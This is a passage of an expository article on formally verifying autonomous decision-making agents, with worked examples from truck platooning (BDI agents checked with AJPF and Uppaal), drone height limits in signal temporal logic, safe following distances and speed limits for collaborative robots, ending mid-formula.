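# Verification of adaptive decision-making agents in cooperative driving, unmanned aircraft and production equipment

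## Agents that adapt and the limits set on them

The verification of adaptive decision-making agents is a branch of engineering and computer science that deals with machines that choose their own actions, change how they choose over time, and still have to stay within fixed limits. The agent is the part of the machine that chooses what to do next, based on what it senses and its goals. It is adaptive if training, online tuning or reprogramming changes how it chooses. The limits are the distances, speeds, energies, times and tolerances that the machine must keep to, and together they make up its performance envelope. Verifying the agent means showing, by mathematical argument or exhaustive search, that it stays within these limits.

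A typical road case is a truck joining a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other at short gaps and coordinate by radio. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies a procedure in which the truck's agent asks the lead vehicle for a specific place in the line. The leader tells the vehicle behind that place to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres, and only then sends its agreement, so that the agent does not start the lane change before there is room for the truck. The driver then changes lane, automatic speed control brings the truck closer to the vehicle ahead, and automatic steering takes over when the distance is less than 20 metres. The gap then shrinks to its normal 5 metres or so.

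When a delivery drone meets another drone head-on, each drone's agent has seconds to turn, climb or hold course, and neither controls the other aircraft. Crewed aircraft that meet head-on both turn right, which works because both pilots follow the rule. A drone's agent also has to cope with aircraft that don't follow it.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory robot arm that helps a worker assemble a table at a shared bench. The robot holds out a table leg and should let go only when the worker's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all correct.

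### The loop and the agent's place in it

These machines all sense, decide, act, and sense again to register what the action did. This loop has more stages in a self-driving car. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a car that repeatedly senses, works out its own position, perceives the objects around it, predicts their motion, plans, checks the plan, selects a command and carries it out. Their design has a learned channel and a second channel that can approve the learned channel's command, reject it, or switch to a fallback manoeuvre, a simple verified action such as braking to a stop.

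The decision-making agent occupies only the top layer of the control loop. In the platoon system of Kamali and colleagues, feedback controllers at the bottom continuously correct speed and steering. A layer above them turns sensor readings into facts, such as that the truck is close enough to the vehicle ahead. The agent receives these facts, along with messages from other vehicles, and returns instructions such as "switch steering to automatic".

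Separating the agent's decisions from the continuous control below them makes proof much easier. An agent that picks among a few actions based on a few facts has a finite number of situations to check, and control engineers have well-established mathematics for the continuous part. A neural network that maps sensor readings straight to steering commands lacks this separation and needs different methods.

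### What changes when an agent adapts

The truck's agent follows plans that a programmer wrote. It behaves differently in different traffic, but it is not yet adaptive, because it will respond to the same facts and messages in the same way tomorrow as it does today. An adaptive agent's responses may change, so for verification it is important to know when they change and what stays fixed.

Some agents learn only before they enter service. Engineers train a policy, the rule that maps what the agent senses to what it does, and then freeze it. They can analyse the policy once, as a fixed though very large mathematical function, and the result holds until someone retrains the policy.

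Other agents keep a fixed structure in service but adjust its parameters. A truck might lengthen its following distance on a wet road, or a robot arm might refine its estimate of the load in its gripper. A proof can cover all the allowed values in advance if the parameters must stay within a stated range, but without such a limit a monitor has to check the agent's commands as they are issued.

Some agents' plans or programs change in service. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) studies agents whose plans are small state machines and which modify those plans in the field by evolutionary learning. One intended application is an automated factory that adapts to equipment failures but must keep within its tolerances. After such a change, the old proof does not cover the new plan, so someone must either check the new plan or show that this kind of change could not have broken the property.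 People also rewrite agents' programs. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) describes a platoon agent that reuses an earlier program with minor changes. Because the proof was modular, the engineers did not have to recheck the old properties.

Farrell and colleagues also count switching components, modes or tasks as adaptation. If engineers wrote all the modes beforehand, such a system is in principle no harder to verify than a fixed program, because one model can include every mode.

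The available methods do not cover all of this equally:

- Neural-network verification handles frozen policies. Its result lapses with the next update of the network.
- Model checking, an automatic search through every reachable state of a model, handles any plan that stays the same for long enough to finish the search. For plans that change in service, the speed of rechecking decides whether the method is usable.
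- A safety filter, a component that changes or replaces a command that could lead outside the envelope, can work with frozen, tuned and rewritten agents alike, since it examines the command and not the process that produced it. It does rely on a model of the machine's own motion. A filter that assumes good brakes gives little protection to a truck with worn ones.

### Why testing alone is weak

An alternative to proof is to run the machine for a long time and count the failures. This works for modest reliability targets, but measuring the rate of rare, serious failures would take a discouragingly long time.

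Suppose every hour of operation carries the same small probability $p$ of a dangerous failure, independently of every other hour. The chance of $n$ hours without failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a clean record a 5% chance solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ hours without a failure.

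Supporting a claim of less than one failure per 100 million hours takes about 300 million failure-free hours, as tabulated by Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Running day and night, one machine would need about 34,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 34 years. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take at least hundreds of millions of test miles, and for some measures hundreds of billions. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

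As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% confidence level means that a machine worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the machine is good enough, but that claim requires a prior, a judgement about the failure rate made before the test.

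Another assumption is that future inputs have the same distribution as past inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. The input combination that triggers this mode never occurred in the operating history but occurs now and then in the new application, and the software fails each time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

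Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most such statistics for software, arguing that software does not wear out at random as hardware does. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program which fails in some circumstances will always fail in them, but argue that those circumstances arise at random times. Their reply seems sound in principle, but it helps little here because the circumstances that make an agent fail can change as it adapts. Daniels and Tudor hold that after any change to the software, data collection must start again unless somebody can justify keeping the old data.

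*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much earlier evidence counts after a mild change, in which an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic prior consistent with that and the assessor's other stated beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 failure-free summer scenarios, those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence in the safety target from 0.844 to about 0.899, and further winter driving adds very little. The paper applies similar reasoning to a thoroughly retrained component. How much the old evidence counts then depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old,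 and nobody yet knows whether that is true of an agent that has just learned something.

Zhao and colleagues give one argument for still counting miles driven with earlier versions of the learned part. If a simple safety subsystem without learned parts catches most of the agent's mistakes, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant as the agent changes. But the argument then depends mainly on the subsystem, which must itself be verified.

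### A model small enough to search by hand

Testing still finds faults, and engineers need it to check their models against real machines. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone are insufficient for autonomous robots and turns to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating and proving what a system does. Model checking is the most common of these methods, used in 130 of the 181 papers surveyed in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025). Only 31 of the 181 papers dealt with a learned component or something similar.

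A model is a simplified description of a system, and a small model of the truck joining the platoon shows how model checking works. The truck is alone, waiting, crossing into the lane, or joined, and the gap in the platoon is open or closed, which makes eight conceivable states. The truck starts alone with the gap closed, and five moves are possible.

| Move | Possible when | Result |
|---|---|---|
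| Truck requests a place | truck alone | truck waiting |
| Leader opens the gap | truck waiting, gap closed | gap open |
| Truck starts its lane change | truck waiting, gap open | truck crossing |
| Truck completes its lane change | truck crossing | truck joined |
| Leader closes the gap | gap open | gap closed |

The leader needs the last move so that it can tighten the platoon after a successful join, or stop holding a gap open for a truck that never comes.

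A specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, precise enough for a program to decide whether a behaviour meets it. Here, the specification is that the truck is never crossing while the gap is closed. A model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible move, and finds a run in which the truck requests a place, the leader opens the gap, the truck starts across, and the leader closes the gap. A run that violates the specification is called a counterexample. It is often the most useful result of the search because it shows the engineer what to repair. Here, the repair is to forbid the leader from closing the gap while the truck is crossing. A second search then reaches six of the eight states, but not the one in which the truck is crossing while the gap is closed.

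Gordon notes that the computation needed to check a property of a whole group grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten copies of this toy example would together have about a billion conceivable states.

An invariant can remove the need to search through the system's states. It is a condition that, once true, stays true whatever the system does next. One example is "if the truck is crossing, the gap is open". This holds at the start because the truck is not crossing. The truck can begin to cross only when the gap is open, and after the repair the leader cannot close the gap during the crossing. No other move can break the condition, so it always holds.

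The toy model has no clock, which makes it an over-approximation of a real platoon. It contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot happen, so if it contains no violation, neither does the real platoon. Kamali and colleagues used this when they replaced "a message arrives within three seconds" with "a message arrives at some point" before checking their agent's decisions. However, an over-approximation can produce false alarms. Suppose the real leader always keeps the gap open for at least a minute, a truck starts across only in the first 30 seconds, and a lane change never takes more than 25 seconds. Then the counterexample above could never occur on the road, and the unrepaired design would be safe, but an engineer would have to add a clock to the model to show this.

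### "Never" and "eventually"

The requirement on the gap is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. A progress requirement, which computer scientists usually call liveness, means that something good must eventually happen, such as the truck joining. A finite run can violate the safety requirement, but only an infinite run can violate the progress requirement, because after any finite run the truck might still join.

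The repaired toy example contains an endless loop in which the leader opens the gap, the truck stays where it is, and the leader closes the gap and opens it again. To exclude this loop, engineers add an assumption, for example that a driver who is repeatedly offered a gap will eventually take it. The proof then applies only to cases where that assumption is true.

With all five moves deleted, the truck stays alone forever. It meets the safety requirement because it never crosses into a closed gap, but it never joins. The truck would also satisfy "every request eventually leads to a join", since it never makes a request. Kamali and colleagues proved both a safety requirement and a requirement of eventual action for their agent. It never starts the lane change without the leader's agreement, and it eventually starts one if its request eventually brings agreement. Farrell and colleagues warn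 that badly chosen constraints can have the same effect on a full-scale system, leaving it safe only because it has hardly any autonomy.

How safe it is to do nothing depends on the machine. Farrell and colleagues call a system passively safe if it remains safe as long as it performs no actions. A robot arm with its brakes on is close to passively safe, but a truck that stops suddenly in the middle of a platoon is not, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight. For trucks and drones, engineers therefore have to verify the fallback manoeuvre as well as the agent.

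## Writing the limits as formulas

An early safety requirement for a self-driving car might be that it must always keep a safe distance from anything ahead, so that it never collides. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a requirement like this, which is too vague for a program to check. It contains no distance, no limit on what the objects ahead may do, and no figure for the brakes. Their replacement names a critical position $x_c$ and a critical speed $v_c$. If $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its speed, then

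$$x \ge x_c \;\rightarrow\; v \le v_c$$

must hold at all times, where the arrow means "if ... then". At a red light, $x_c$ is the stop line and $v_c$ is zero.

No agent could keep this rule from every starting state. A car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs $25^2/(2 \cdot 6) \approx 52$ metres to stop, so at 40 metres from the line it will certainly break the rule, even though it has not done so yet. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore prove conditional statements: if the car starts where it can still stop, and its brakes are as good as assumed, it never passes the line at speed.

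To write a limit as a formula, an engineer has to name measurable quantities, set thresholds, and state the timing and assumptions. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in using formal methods.

### A height limit for a drone

Suppose a drone may fly no higher than 120 m and, if it exceeds that limit, must return to 120 m or below within five seconds. The formula must specify which height is limited, because on a hillside the height above the ground differs from the height above the take-off point. Let $h$ be the height above the ground.

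Temporal logic is a language for requirements about time, such as "always", "never before" and "within five seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version for measured quantities such as height and speed. It writes $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually", with the time window as a subscript. The drone requirement becomes two formulas, a strict limit and a recovery rule:

$$G\,(h \le 120)$$

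$$G\,\big(h > 120 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,5]}\,(h \le 120)\big)$$

A flight that keeps the strict limit never triggers the recovery rule, so requiring both formulas is the same as requiring the strict limit alone. If only the recovery rule is required, the drone may climb to any height for up to five seconds. The English sentence left unclear which rule was required. An engineer would probably want the recovery rule together with a hard ceiling, for example at 130 m.

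STL also gives each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the formula, or how badly it violates it. For $h \le 120$ at a single instant, the value is $120 - h$, which is positive below the limit and negative above it. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, because one bad moment is enough for a violation. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its window, because one good moment is enough. For the recovery rule this works out as

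$$\min_{t}\; \max_{t \le s \le t+5} \big(120 - h(s)\big).$$

Here are two flights with one height reading per second. Both drones stay at 110 m afterwards.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A (m) | 112 | 118 | 123 | 126 | 124 | 121 | 117 | 112 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Flight B (m) | 112 | 118 | 123 | 126 | 125 | 124 | 123 | 122 | 119 | 114 | 110 |

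Both flights peak at 126 m, so both have a robustness of −6 for the strict limit. For the recovery rule, flight A's worst window runs from second 1 to second 6, where its lowest height is 117 m, so its robustness is +3. Flight B's worst window runs from second 2 to second 7, where its lowest height is 122 m, so its robustness is −2.

These values are in metres, so they can be compared with sensor error. If every reading in flight A is wrong by less than 3 m, the flight still passes. But the values don't measure lateness. A drone that hovers at 121 m for an hour has a robustness of −1, better than flight B, which was about a second late. This matters when an agent is trained to maximise robustness.

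The recovery rule also has a loophole. A drone can climb above 120 m for four seconds, dip to 119 m, and repeat this indefinitely without violating the rule. Replacing the end of the formula with $F_{[0,5]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,(h \le 120)$ closes the loophole by requiring the drone to return to 120 m or below within five seconds and stay there for ten seconds.

### A regulator's rules for a black-box policy

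A regulator may have to judge a trained policy without seeing inside it. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) tested in *ROVER* whether STL rules can work in that situation. They recorded 100 runs of a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart and computed each run's robustness for three rules. In their method, a regulator passes these results to a designer, who changes the training rewards and retrains the policy. They did the same with a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

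| Rule | Runs that passed before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Car that leaves the track returns within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
| Car in a sharp turn does not accelerate until the turn levels out | 87% | 95% |
| Robot that turns sharply is turning gently within 50 steps, for at least 5 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot reaches its goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
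| Robot closer than 0.5 m to an obstacle moves away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

These gains average 39.5 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 43.8, which would be the average only if the robot's turning rule had improved by 53 points rather than the 27 reported in the paper's results.

The track rule has the same form and the same loophole as the drone's recovery rule. The robot's turning rule avoids this loophole by requiring five gentle steps in a row.

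So a regulator's rule can be formalised and checked without access to the policy's internals, at least for simple rules like these. The check covers only the recorded runs, and Sakano and colleagues do not address how to find rare failures. Retraining also left some of the worst behaviour in place. On the track rule, the worst run had a robustness of −19 before and after retraining. Every violation of that rule had this value, presumably because a surface either is track or is not, so robustness gave no more information than a pass or fail result. On the acceleration rule, violations became rarer but their average robustness fell from −1.56 to −2.13.

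### The following distance of a car

The drone's threshold was given, but engineers have to derive the one for a car following another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derive it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules in mathematical form that they developed at Mobileye. RSS requires that the car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. It does not require that the car never be in one, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

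The worst case for the follower is that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The follower reacts only after a time $\rho$, and until then it may even be accelerating at a rate $a$. If its speed was $v_r$, it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ during this time and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, which takes at most another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$. The leader, which was travelling at $v_f$, stops after $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$. The gap has to cover the difference:

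$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the derivation assumes that the leader brakes harder than the follower. Once the follower is faster, it stays faster until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the follower brakes harder, the gap can be smallest while both cars are still moving, and the formula can give too short a distance.

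With both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 6$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², a reaction time of one second gives $25 + 1 + 60.75 - 39.06 \approx 47.7$ metres.

| Reaction time | Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 47.7 m |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 3.1 m |

A 5-metre gap in a platoon requires closely matched brakes as well as the short reaction time that radio provides. At this speed, if the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower must be able to brake at about 7.64 m/s² or more, a rate no more than 5% below the leader's. A loaded truck behind an empty one may well be unable to do so.

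Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to show that this distance prevents collisions in the motion model and that any shorter distance allows a collision. Their model leaves out tyre friction and other factors, and the result depends on the assumed braking limits. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the one-second case needs 55.5 metres, and a follower at 47.7 metres is nearly 8 metres too close.

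A higher $b_{\max}$ in the formula accounts for leaders that brake harder, but makes the car follow at a greater distance. In the extreme, the follower assumes the leader could stop instantly and keeps almost 87 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what one driver may assume about another. This seems right, since no proof can settle how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake.

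### Interlocks, tolerances and throughput

The performance envelope of production equipment usually mixes several kinds of limit. An interlock prevents a dangerous combination, such as a press that moves while its guard is open. A tolerance keeps a measurement close to its target, and a throughput requirement sets a minimum output. For a press that punches 10 mm holes, they might be:

- interlock: $G\,(\text{guard open} \rightarrow \text{press stopped})$
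- tolerance: $G\,(\text{hole finished} \rightarrow |d - 10| \le 0.05)$, with the diameter $d$ in millimetres
- throughput: at least 330 parts in any hour

The throughput requirement rules out a press that stays safe by never running, but it can also conflict with the interlock. If each part takes 10 seconds, 330 parts take 55 minutes, so the press can meet both requirements only if workers keep the guard open for no more than about five minutes an hour. This assumption about workers' behavior is easy to leave out of the machine's requirements.

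### Speed and energy limits for robots beside people

A robot arm that works beside people may hit them, so its envelope includes limits on contact. The main documents are ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's four modes of working together: the robot makes a monitored stop, a person guides it by hand, it keeps a distance that depends on speed, or it limits the power and force of any contact.

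Only the last mode has limits for collisions. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopts these limits unchanged. They are based partly on a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 body regions. For contacts shorter than half a second, the allowed force is at least twice that for longer contacts.

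To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them. The energy that goes into the spring during a collision at speed $v$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)$. A spring under the force $F$ stores $F^2/(2k)$. Setting these equal at the highest allowed force gives

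$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

For a hand, the specification uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 12 kg and the force limit is 280 N. Then $\mu$ is 0.57 kg, the contact energy must stay below about 0.52 joules, and the robot may move at up to 1.35 m/s. If the hand is clamped against a table, it cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy object. Then $\mu$ rises to 12 kg and the speed limit drops to 0.30 m/s.

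Zanella and colleagues point out that the collision model in ISO/TS 15066 leaves out this clamped case. They also criticise its estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. The true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. The estimate is often too cautious, but in some poses it is too low and so allows too high a speed.

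The definitions of contact are also inconsistent. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that one definition of "quasi-static contact" requires only that the body part cannot move away, while another also requires the force to last for some time. If a robot pins a hand and backs off at once, the contact meets only the first definition. They describe five ways to assess such a contact. Two of these give the two speeds calculated above, so the speed limit for the same robot and the same accident can differ by a factor of more than four.

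In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler rule, the reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2, which treats any contact as safe as long as the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at this speed, and that the rule is suitable only for blunt robots. In the spring model, a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg moving at 0.25 m/s presses on a clamped hand with about 237 N, while one of 50 kg reaches about 484 N.

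Sharp edges are a separate problem because they concentrate force on a small area. Thumm and colleagues cite tissue experiments in which even the standard's ordinary contact limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged part hit a clamped body part. A proof that a heavy or sharp robot never exceeds 0.25 m/s could therefore be correct even though the robot can still injure someone's hands.

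### From restricted English to logic

NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) for the many engineers who write requirements but do not write temporal logic. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), the user enters a requirement in a restricted form of English and FRET translates it into temporal logic. A simulator helps the user see what the formula means. Each sentence has fixed slots for the operating mode, condition, component, timing and response, and an optional slot for a probability. The drone's recovery rule would be roughly "Upon height > 120 the drone shall within 5 seconds satisfy height <= 120".

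*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people dress. This produced 117 different formal requirements, because some sentences contained several obligations and others repeated the same one. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. "High accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, so the robot may miss one in ten, which was not clear from the English wording.

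The word "immediately" appears in 44 of the 117 requirements. In the logic it means "at the same time step", which no physical robot can achieve exactly. If a formula requires motion to stop immediately when the robot loses track of the user, it therefore needs a separate argument about how long the arm takes to stop.

FRET can also check whether any system could meet a set of requirements together. For the dressing robot, it found a real conflict. Under one requirement, the robot must confirm a command immediately if there is ambiguity or risk. Under two others, it must first use several input channels if the spoken command is incomplete or the background noise is too loud. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a repair but do not report whether the repaired set passes. Many other failures arose because the requirements left the robot's initial state open. Some checks ran out of time. The method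 also ignores probabilities.

### When the specification is wrong

A consistent specification can still fail to express what people meant. Two requirements for the dressing robot were to listen for the user's speech while playing audio and to stop the audio when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the audio to stop once the robot *detects* speech. The formula does not require the robot to listen, so a robot with a broken microphone would satisfy it. The same can happen with any rule whose condition is something the agent has to detect for itself.

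Reading the formulas carefully may not be enough to catch such mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given STL specifications would guarantee that a team wins a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to accept specifications, including most of those that allowed their team to lose, which is the worst kind of error in a safety review. Translating the formulas into English or decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines similar misunderstandings among people trained in the subject.

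Reviewers who know their machine well and have more time might do better than players of an unfamiliar game. Still, it seems wise to test a specification as programmers test software, on runs whose right verdict is already known. The drone that keeps bobbing above 120 m and the robot with the dead microphone would be good test cases. Tests on real equipment help too. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with 20 requirements written in FRET. Some appeared to hold in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed exposed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

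## Checking the decisions of platoon and aircraft agents

Formulas about heights, gaps and forces describe what a machine does. To check why its agent made a decision, a formula must also refer to the information and aim behind that decision, and most programs do not store these where a checker could access them.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Its beliefs are statements it currently treats as true, such as "the leader has agreed". Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what it should bring about, such as joining the platoon. A plan lists the actions to take towards a goal when certain beliefs hold, and an intention is a plan that the agent has started to carry out. These terms are metaphors, and a belief is a database entry that can be wrong.

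Kamali and colleagues wrote their truck's agent in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. The goal of joining a platoon has six plans:

| What the agent believes | What it does | What it then waits for |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has not agreed | Sets speed and steering to manual, asks for a place | The leader's agreement |
| The leader has agreed, the truck has not changed lane | Keeps both on manual, calls for the lane change | The end of the lane change |
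| The truck is in the lane but too far back | Switches speed control to automatic | A distance below 20 metres |
| The truck is close enough, only speed control is automatic | Switches steering to automatic | – |
| The truck is close enough, both controls are manual | Switches both to automatic | – |
| All of these steps are complete | Tells the leader that it has joined | The leader's confirmation |

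During the first wait, the gap in the platoon opens to about 17 metres, and during the last one it closes again.

The goal stays active until the agent can conclude from its beliefs that it has joined. If all goes well, each plan runs at most once. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the agent needs no separate program, because the first row applies again. The agent returns speed and steering to the driver and sends a new request.

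Because each plan states its conditions, a checker can test whether the agent ever acts without the right reason. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that this is the most important thing to verify about an agent. Writing $\mathbf{B}$ for "the agent believes", they replace the requirement

$$G\,\neg\text{bad} \quad\text{with}\quad G\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}.$$

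The first formula means that nothing bad ever happens, and the second means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The second is much easier to check because it concerns only the agent's internal state, but it is a weaker guarantee. If a faulty sensor reports 15 metres when the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, the agent will switch on automatic steering too early, even though the proof about its decisions is still correct.

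Dennis and colleagues accept this limitation. A proof about the real world needs a model of it, and they point out that the model's assumptions can be so deeply embedded that even the modellers overlook them. They prefer to check the agent's choices under every combination of incoming information and leave control engineers to analyse the effects of its actions. Explicit reasons also help after an accident, because investigators can see what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve.

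These agents follow programmed plans and do not learn. Kamali and colleagues note in the 2017 journal version of their paper that the BDI approach has no built-in mechanism for learning from past behaviour.

### Checking the code that drives the truck

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker that works directly on the agent program, because a separate model of the agent might differ from the program in the truck. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, such as a message arriving or not, Java PathFinder follows one branch to its end and then returns to try the others. AJPF does the same for agent programs and can test properties involving the agent's beliefs and goals.

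The agent's program is largely deterministic, so most branches come from outside it. Kamali and colleagues supplied two small automata, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. One represents the truck's responses to commands, the other represents messages from other vehicles, and neither has a clock.

Besides the rule against changing lane without the leader's agreement, AJPF confirmed that the agent switches on automatic speed control only if it believes that the truck has changed lane, and automatic steering only if it believes that the truck is close enough to the vehicle ahead. When leaving the platoon, the agent switches off automatic speed control only if it believes that the leader has agreed.

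This check took around 12 hours in the 2016 paper. Java PathFinder is already slow, and the agent layer makes it at least ten times slower. The journal version reports about 20 minutes, using automata that produce only inputs a real truck and radio could plausibly deliver, so the proof does not cover completely unexpected inputs. Its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties.

In an early version of the environment, the automaton reported success whenever the agent called for a lane change. AJPF therefore could not reveal that the agent had no plans for a failed lane change. Kamali and colleagues discovered the problem in a driving simulator, then corrected both the environment and the agent.

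### A timed model of the whole platoon

AJPF cannot handle deadlines and would take far too long to check several agents together, so Kamali and colleagues used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, for both tasks. A timed automaton has clocks as well as states, so a move between states can have a condition such as "at least 15 and at most 25 seconds after the lane change began".

The agent's program is too detailed for such a model, so the journal version describes how to shrink it. AJPF's search produces a graph of 1,396 states, many of which differ only in beliefs that no other part of the system can observe. Deleting those beliefs and merging equivalent states leaves 34 states. The researchers then wrote the final 29-location Uppaal automaton by hand because the two tools represent a step differently. In the 2016 paper, they had built the whole timed model by hand, then extracted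 formulas from it and checked them on the agent's code to test whether the model matched the program.

Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to verify the properties for a platoon with a leader and three other vehicles. One property is that whenever the leader has agreed to let a truck join, the vehicle that will follow the truck has already reported a wider gap. Another is that the gap closes again after the truck has joined.

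The check is fast mainly because the leader handles one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events. This restriction also makes the platoon safer. Without it, one vehicle could drop back to leave the platoon while the vehicle behind it drops back to let a truck in. If the first vehicle left before the truck had joined, the platoon would have an unusually long gap and might try to close it while the truck was moving in.

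Uppaal also confirmed that every completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds and every completed departure 30 to 50. However, the published step times give different totals. A lane change is listed as $20 \pm 5$ seconds, and adjusting the gap and closing up on the vehicle ahead as $10 \pm 5$ seconds each. A join requires two gap adjustments, a lane change and a closing-up, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds by these figures, and a departure 20 to 40. The verified bounds fit exactly if a lane change takes 20 to 30 seconds and each of the other steps 10 to 20, so the model probably used those values. Uppaal cannot detect such a mismatch because it uses whatever durations the model contains.

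### Combining the two results

AJPF examined the real program in a world without clocks, and Uppaal examined a world with clocks but only a sketch of the program. Kamali and colleagues give a theorem for combining the results. For two vehicles, let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the agents' programs, $V_1$ and $V_2$ the timed models of the vehicles, and $C$ the timed model of the radio link. A prime marks a simplified version: $V'$ and $C'$ have no clocks, and $A'$ retains only the agent's inputs and outputs. The symbol $\parallel$ means "running together with", and $\models$ means "satisfies". If

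$$V_1' \parallel A_1 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a, \qquad V_2' \parallel A_2 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a,$$

$$V_1 \parallel A_1' \parallel C \parallel A_2' \parallel V_2 \models \varphi_t,$$

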